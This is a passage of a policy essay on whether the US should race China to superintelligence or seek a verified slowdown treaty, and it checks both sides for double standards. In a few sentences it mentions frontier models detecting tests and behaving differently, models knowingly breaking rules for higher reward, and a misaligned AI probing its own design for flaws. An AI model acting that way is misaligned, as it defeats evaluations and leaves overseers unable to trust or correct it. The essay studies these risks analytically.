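One sensible response is to prepare for a deal without predicting that one will happen. In August 2026 IFP, an American think tank, recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures. IFP said this would create "option value" because it would let a later government choose whether to pursue a deal.

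### Planning on a deal that never comes

The opposite mistake is to neglect work that would help if negotiation failed. Suppose that concentrating on diplomacy doubles the chance of a slowdown from 5 to 10 percent. If the risk is 40 percent with a slowdown and 75 percent in an unrestricted race, this lowers the overall risk by 1.75 percentage points. But if neglecting technical work and security raises the risk in an unrestricted race from 75 to 77 percent, that cancels the benefit. Carlsmith supports significant effort on restraint, but disagrees with advocates who want the AI safety community to virtually abandon technical work.

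*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* makes a related criticism of plans that fail if any one of their conditions is false. It counts eight conditions in Google's safety plan of April 2025. If the conditions were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all eight were true would be only 43 percent. A plan that needs a willing American president, a willing Chinese leader and working verification has the same weakness, so it needs alternatives that do not depend on all three.

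The Plan A team has moved in this direction. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret writing a scenario in which almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. In *How to pace the US frontier*, his group proposes rules that the United States could adopt alone:

- Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish.
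- Alternatively, they could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.

The team thinks these would also be promising under an international agreement. But a rule that works well under an agreement can do harm without one. In Gan's model, where the follower keeps racing, holding back the models used for research, which is the general approach of a nine-month rule, raises the global risk of catastrophe from 80 to 87 percent, because it slows the leader most at the end, when the follower can catch up. Requirements on how companies use their compute can lower the risk to 41 percent. These results depend on the same borrowed judgements as the rest of the model, but they are a reason to test each rule against the case where China does not reciprocate.

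A deal could also collapse and leave a more dangerous race than before, as *Plan A by AI 2040* warns. Whether a deal is worth trying depends heavily on how dangerous it is to race now. Suppose someone puts the risk at 75 percent with a race, 15 percent with a deal that lasts, and 90 percent with a deal that collapses. For them, the deal is worth trying if it has more than a 20 percent chance of lasting. For someone who puts those risks at 10, 3 and 30 percent, it would need a 74 percent chance. One of Plan A's authors gives a slowdown roughly even odds of lasting ten years, which would be good enough for the first person but not for the second.

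## Whether negotiation is held to a different standard

Anyone choosing between a race and a deal has to estimate how likely researchers are to solve alignment in time and how likely governments are to cooperate. In December 2022 Grace argued that people worried about AI judged the two by very different standards. She condensed years of conversations into a short dialogue. In it, some people fear that AI will kill everyone, so they set out to design a godlike, perfectly good AI first. When others call this extremely ambitious, the worried people reply that it is important and that they are extremely smart. After a decade and a half they give up. The others then suggest trying to stop people from building the dangerous AI. The worried people answer that this would mean coordinating a great many people, and that they may be arrogant but they are not delusional.

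Grace calls this a "can't do attitude". She writes that if Eliezer Yudkowsky had taken the same attitude to alignment in 2005, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up, and there would be no AI safety community. She thinks some attempts to slow AI would probably help, but could be persuaded otherwise. She objects that people dismissed a whole class of options without studying it nearly as much as they studied alignment.

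That complaint is partly out of date, because MIRI, the AI Futures Project and others have since worked out treaties and inspection schemes in detail. But people can still apply unequal standards to well-studied options. This charge takes five main forms, and each has a reasonable defence.

### Solvable machines and fixed governments

Some writers expect effort to solve alignment but treat political obstacles as fixed. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written when GPT-4 was the strongest model, is optimistic about alignment because researchers can test a method, see what goes wrong and correct it. It argues that a pause would break this loop by confining researchers to models they can already align fairly well. It also predicts that a pause would push AI development into places that had not joined. One reader replied that this prediction assumes international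 arms control is impossible, and that the post never argued for that assumption.

A defender could say that research accumulates, whereas a new president can undo the last one's agreement. This is true of most engineering but less true of alignment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently. Researchers may therefore learn less from good behaviour in a test than the optimists expect.

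Politics also changes more than pessimists assume. Grace notes that many people changed their minds about COVID-19 in February 2020, and argues that each year of delay gives governments another year to change theirs. She also guessed, while admitting she had little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce "a decent slow-down". But that optimistic guess has done poorly. By September 2026 the heads of the three companies with the strongest American models favoured a slower pace, but so far there have been only short, partial pauses.

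### A rival who never reacts

Race arguments often assume that a rival has already decided what to do, while one's own side can still choose. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* objects that the case for an American project to gain a decisive strategic advantage is straightforward only if the rest of the world does not react. Other countries do react, as the Soviet Union did to the American atomic bomb.

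Grace argues that if the United States wants to limit AI and is deterred only by the expectation that China would continue, then China is in an excellent position to reduce the danger. It could propose a mutual slowdown, and the United States would accept. Anyone who believes this about the United States, she argues, should be trying to tell people in China. When she made this argument, she had just written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred had replied. Trump's statements in 2026 suggest that the premise is false and that fear of China is not the only obstacle to a deal, because he rejected limits on the ground that America was winning.

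Some writers also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public conduct to suggest that it is racing. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep telling each other that it already is. Scott Alexander took a similar view in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). He described China's strategy as "fast follow", in which it accepts models one or two years behind and tries to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner.

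There is evidence on the other side. Roussel and colleagues recount how the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, answered calls for a ban on superintelligence by pointing to Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba. Wu had announced a road map to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. This was a company's plan rather than a national programme, but a government could have such a programme without saying so publicly.

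An American adviser can influence American policy far more than Chinese policy, and so has some reason to treat China's conduct as outside anyone's control. But China's conduct can still depend on what the United States does. The adviser should therefore take as given how China would respond to each American policy, without assuming that it would respond to all of them by racing.

When they discuss threats, many race advocates accept that a rival's behavior can be influenced. Aschenbrenner expects China to take a deal once it is clearly losing, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to hold back for fear of sabotage. They could reply that offers, unlike threats, depend on trusting the rival to keep its word. This is a good reason to insist on verification, but it does not show that offers cannot change what a rival does.

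### Visible enough to attack, too hidden to inspect

A government has to know where chips go to deny them to a rival, and it has to detect a rival's project early to deter it with threats of sabotage. Advocates of these policies assume that governments can monitor rivals well enough to do this, yet some of them think nobody could detect cheating on a treaty. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that chip export controls "appear to mostly just work", but he also gave "the lack of any meaningful enforcement mechanism" as a reason why authoritarian countries would never agree to stop.

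Holding a treaty to a stricter standard than chip controls is partly justified. Controls can leak badly and still preserve a lead, because the leading country keeps advancing. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers have supplied about a third of China's computing power, yet the United States still has far more. Under a halt, the leader stops advancing, so even a small hidden project could eventually overtake it. A treaty therefore requires better information than an export ban, and for longer.

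Amodei has also denied that his support for chip controls conflicts with his worry about races. He told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were evenly matched at every stage, it would make sense for both to keep advancing the technology. Anthropic likewise presents a commanding American lead as a way to avoid a destabilising contest. Supporting chip controls is consistent with worrying about races if the leader uses its advantage to slow down and the follower does not respond by trying harder.

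The defence does not work for deterrence. A threat of sabotage is useful only if a government can tell, in time, that its rival is approaching dominance. Treaty inspectors would look for much the same thing, with access to the sites. Evidence from satellites and spies that is good enough to justify an attack on a data centre should also be good enough to justify an inspection.

### Perfect treaties and unfinished plans

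Critics often won't take a treaty seriously unless it would cover every case and stop every violator. Grace suspects that this comes from a bad mental habit of treating any pressure as unlimited and any partial obstacle as useless, though she adds that her diagnosis may be unfair. People with this habit dismiss a delay if it cannot last for ever, or a regulation if it would miss one dangerous project.

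Governments built nuclear arms control in pieces over decades, and each treaty left most of the problem unsolved. But negotiators need to agree on what they are trying to achieve. In 2021, governments declared that a pandemic treaty was urgently needed without settling what it should do. The eventual text contains few firm commitments and leaves each country in charge of its own health policy.

Plans to win a race also have large gaps. In *Winning arms races*, Gwern asks what the winner would do next. The United States built the first atomic bomb, which ensured that other countries would want one, but had no workable plan for that. Gwern dismisses the idea of asking the AGI for a way out as "an unserious response". Rendall and colleagues find a similar gap in Aschenbrenner's plan, which requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either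 intimidate China into accepting American terms or disarm it without unacceptable harm.

The best reason to hold a treaty to a higher standard than safety research is that incomplete safety research still helps whoever uses it, while a treaty that some countries violate may restrain only those that comply. This matters less if a hidden project could never get far, because the treaty could then work despite some violations, just as a tax system works despite some evasion. Partly successful safety research can also be dangerous because, as Rendall and colleagues warn, an AI that seems aligned could make companies and governments complacent.

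Grace goes further and argues that regulators can slow a field without understanding it well, because clumsy rules often slow things down and stopping a car from working takes much less knowledge than making it run. Grace is probably right about the overall pace. But a clumsy rule could slow careful developers more than careless ones, or American developers more than Chinese ones, which is what race advocates worry about.

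### Small costs and large ones

Safety rules add expense and delay, so opponents say they could lose America the race. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the cost of the main American bills of 2025, which would make large developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already run such tests, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year, and he allows $25 million for a company to do the same. The next generation of models might cost $25 billion or more to train, so testing would add about 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for rules that activists might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

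Alexander puts the American advantage in computing power at ten to one, and safety rules costing 2 percent would reduce it to about 9.8 to one. He compares this with the effect of chip policy, using the think tank IFP's projections of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut this to ten times as much, and legal sales of advanced chips could cut it to about twice as much.

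Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years. The table converts his figures into lost time, assuming that equal ratios of computing power are worth equal amounts of time. It also shows the loss if a whole country adopted monitoring that, like OpenAI's, adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed.

| Change | Advantage before | Advantage after | Lead lost |
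|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules costing 2 percent | 10 to 1 | 9.8 to 1 | 3 to 6 days |
| Monitoring costing 20 percent | 10 to 1 | 8.3 to 1 | 1 to 2 months |
| Smuggling at the usual rate | 31 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 6 to 12 months |
| Legal sales of advanced chips | 10 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 8 to 17 months |

Even the more burdensome form of monitoring would reduce America's lead far less than chip sales do. Yet Alexander notes that David Sacks, a strident opponent of safety regulation, also worked to loosen chip controls. Defenders of the sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology and give it less reason to develop its own. Alexander and Amodei both reply that China is determined to make its own chips whatever America sells. The defenders could still be right, but if they count the days that testing would take, they also have to count the eight months of lead lost to chip sales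 and show that the sales would win back more than that.

Alexander's estimates do not help the case for a pause. Stopping alone for a year would give up as much as a year of lead, which could be all of it. A supporter of a pause who cites his 1 or 2 percent is confusing a pause with safety testing, as is an opponent who attacks safety testing as though it were a pause.

### The Manhattan Trap

Some critics think that a race argument defeats itself if its assumptions are accepted. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions that they think race advocates need: that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, know this and care above all about survival. They argue that under these assumptions a race leads to three dangers.

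1. **War.** A rival that sees permanent defeat coming has reason to attack the project first.
2. **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its makers. A large, sudden advantage also suggests very rapid progress, which leaves little time to learn how to control it.
3. **Tyranny at home.** Whoever controls such a system would be stronger than Congress, the courts and the armed forces.

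They conclude that the race is an assurance game.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leader in a race to superintelligence could avoid an attack by its rival, and they find a problem with each. The rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the leader would have no rival to race against. The leader could keep its project secret, but a project of that size is hard to hide. The rival might believe it could still win, but then the race is close and neither side has time for safety. Spying does not help the leader either, because a rival that can steal the research keeps up, and one that cannot has more reason to attack.

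This argument has gaps. A government with an unaware rival might still race to finish before the rival notices. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the rival would attack, because officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres over what looks like harmless research would be an extraordinary step. They think an attack becomes more likely if one side's AI is clearly improving itself very quickly. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the runners-up often ended up fighting, but players in a game risk much less than governments do.

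The assumption about military advantage directly implies that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be catastrophic, but not that control would be difficult. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and show only that very rapid progress makes it more likely. An optimist who expects AI to do the alignment work just as rapidly can accept their assumptions and still want to race.

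The risk of tyranny at home is a serious problem for anyone who wants to race to save democracy. Laws could divide control of the AI system among several institutions, but they would be hard to design well in a rushed, secret project. An advocate of racing could still prefer a risk of American tyranny to what they see as the near-certainty of Chinese tyranny.

Whether these dangers create an assurance game depends on the payoffs, and the paper's two examples lead to different conclusions. In one, each government gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A government that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (The table must list the payoffs in reverse order, since otherwise holding back would always be best.) A government should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

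In the other example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. A treaty would change this decision only if it made the United States more than 90 percent sure that China would not build. If the dangers of war and tyranny raised the total risk of building from 10 to 25 percent, the United States would not build even without a treaty. Katzke and Futerman think those dangers are large, but they do not estimate them.

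AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) claims that the worse the consequences of racing are, the more governments will tolerate imperfect verification. That is true if nothing else changes. But if cheating could bring a decisive military advantage, governments also have much more to lose from being cheated, so they will want better verification.

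The Manhattan Trap also assumes that the rival wants only to survive. Many race advocates think this is true of America but not of China. They can reject this assumption, which makes mutual restraint stable, and still accept the paper's assumption that superintelligence would be decisive. The paper's argument works best against people who think that both governments are defensive and understand the stakes, but that one of them can still win safely without provoking the other.

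### The same test for treaty supporters

To test their opponents' argument, Katzke and Futerman adopt its assumption that governments are rational and well informed. They later rely on the same assumption to conclude that cooperation is achievable, suggesting that neither side would need much verification once each had shown that it was reliably rational. Race advocates may have to accept the assumption to be consistent, but it is not evidence of how Trump or Xi will behave.

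Other supporters of a treaty hold alignment researchers to a stricter standard than governments. *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* argues that the world must halt progress indefinitely because the field of alignment "is not ready" and will not suddenly become ready tomorrow. But governments are not ready either, since the United States and China have not agreed to any limit on development. If unreadiness is a reason not to rely on alignment research, it is also a reason not to rely on a treaty.

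Evidence of political change deserves the same scrutiny. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more politically feasible, citing polling in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That is a large majority, but the respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and their answers are little evidence of what the Chinese government would accept. A treaty supporter who would not accept good scores on an easy test as proof that an AI is aligned should not accept a poll as proof that governments will give up a military advantage.

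Treaty supporters can be just as generous in their assumptions about verification technology. Several of the devices that inspectors would use need years of development, and expecting engineers to finish them on time is optimistic. Some optimism is reasonable, because engineers can attack their own prototypes, find the faults and try again, whereas a mistake in aligning the first superintelligence might be final. This justifies more confidence in monitoring equipment than in alignment, but not the assumption that the equipment will be finished by the time politicians are ready to agree a treaty.

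Plan A is at least open about its generosity, since its authors stipulate that America chooses wisely.

### When a stricter standard is fair

People can reasonably ask more of a plan if its track record is worse. Arms control has had some successes, some cheating and several collapses. Alignment has no record on the task that matters, because nobody has ever aligned a superintelligence. Optimists point to the fairly good behaviour of current models, but those models have also knowingly broken rules to get higher rewards. A treaty would also lack a precedent, since no government has ever given up a technology that it expected to bring world domination. Anyone who counts the lack of a precedent against a treaty should count it against alignment as well.

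Treaties should be examined more sceptically than most engineering plans because opponents will study them for loopholes, while a bridge's designers face no such opponent. But a misaligned AI might look for mistakes in its own design, and it could be better at finding them than any foreign ministry. Rival states at least share an interest in survival, which gives each some reason not to exploit a loophole.

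People's choices also depend on what they have the power to do. An alignment researcher can start work tomorrow but cannot sign a treaty, so choosing research need not imply contempt for diplomacy. In reply to Grace's 2026 post on coordination, one reader argued that even most company heads hold "borrowed" power, which investors and staff might withdraw if progress stopped. This explains why Altman or Amodei might find it hard to stop alone, but not why they could not press for rules that would bind their competitors too. Grace adds that people who say "we" cannot slow down seldom ask whether somebody outside their own group could.

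The most important difference between negotiation and alignment is how much harm failure could do, and failed negotiation would often do less. Talks that fail early leave both countries roughly where they were, with less time. A failed attempt to align a superintelligence could kill everyone, so a plan that depends on alignment should meet a higher standard than a plan to open talks. The comparison is less clear once a treaty is in force, because successful cheating could give one side permanent control, and the treaty's collapse could restart the race at a more dangerous speed.

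How much less clear this is depends on whether domination is as bad as extinction. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who was asked to consider whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman's survival-minded government counts domination and extinction as equally bad, so it has much more reason to gamble than Compton did.

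### A consistency check

A short procedure can reveal most of these double standards.

1. List everything that has to go right, in the laboratory and in politics, including what happens after the plan succeeds.
2. Take each reason for doubting the plan that the argument rejects, and apply it to the plan that the argument favours.
3. Describe the rival once, and use the same description throughout.
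4. Where one plan still faces a stricter standard, name the difference that justifies it.
5. Cut the conclusion back to what remains.

Amodei's January essay makes a moderate race argument, that democracies should use chip controls to gain a few years for safety. This plan works only if the US government enforces the controls, American companies obey common rules, and alignment research succeeds within those few years. Amodei expects China to build its own chips eventually, so his plan also needs an answer to Gwern's question about what comes next.

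Amodei doubts a slowdown because AI is enormously valuable and there is no way to enforce an agreement. He acknowledges that the money is also an obstacle to his own plan. A coalition that can deny China chips already has a means of enforcement, because it could sell China chips on the condition that it accepts inspections. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei criticises people who treat abstract reasoning about incentives as proof that AI will seek power. His claim that China could not be persuaded to stop is also abstract reasoning about incentives, but he is much more confident in it than in the argument about AI.

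Holding negotiation to a different standard is partly fair, because the United States can restrict exports without China's consent. That is a good reason to start with chip controls, but it is not enough to show that slowing down is "fundamentally untenable". The remaining argument is that democracies should build a lead and use it to find out what China would accept. Amodei himself had moved close to this position by September.

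MIRI's case for a halt is the treaty argument to test. The plan requires the United States and China to agree before AI automates AI research. They must then find nearly all the chips, police research, and stop every other country from developing what the halt forbids, possibly for decades. Eventually, either researchers must solve alignment or later governments must do without superintelligence permanently.

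MIRI doubts that AI can solve alignment because nobody has shown that it can be trusted with the job, but nobody has shown that inspectors can police AI research either. MIRI considers carefully how a rival might cheat and does not assume that China will be friendly. It says less about how governments will become worried enough in time, though it admits that they are not yet.

Holding alignment to a stricter standard than negotiation is mostly fair, because governments can repair a treaty if they find its faults early, while a mistake with superintelligence may be impossible to repair. So the argument supports seeking a halt rather than building superintelligence and hoping that alignment turns out to be easy. It does not show that a halt is likely. It also gives no reason to delay alignment research until governments agree, since MIRI would lift the halt only after researchers had solved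 alignment.
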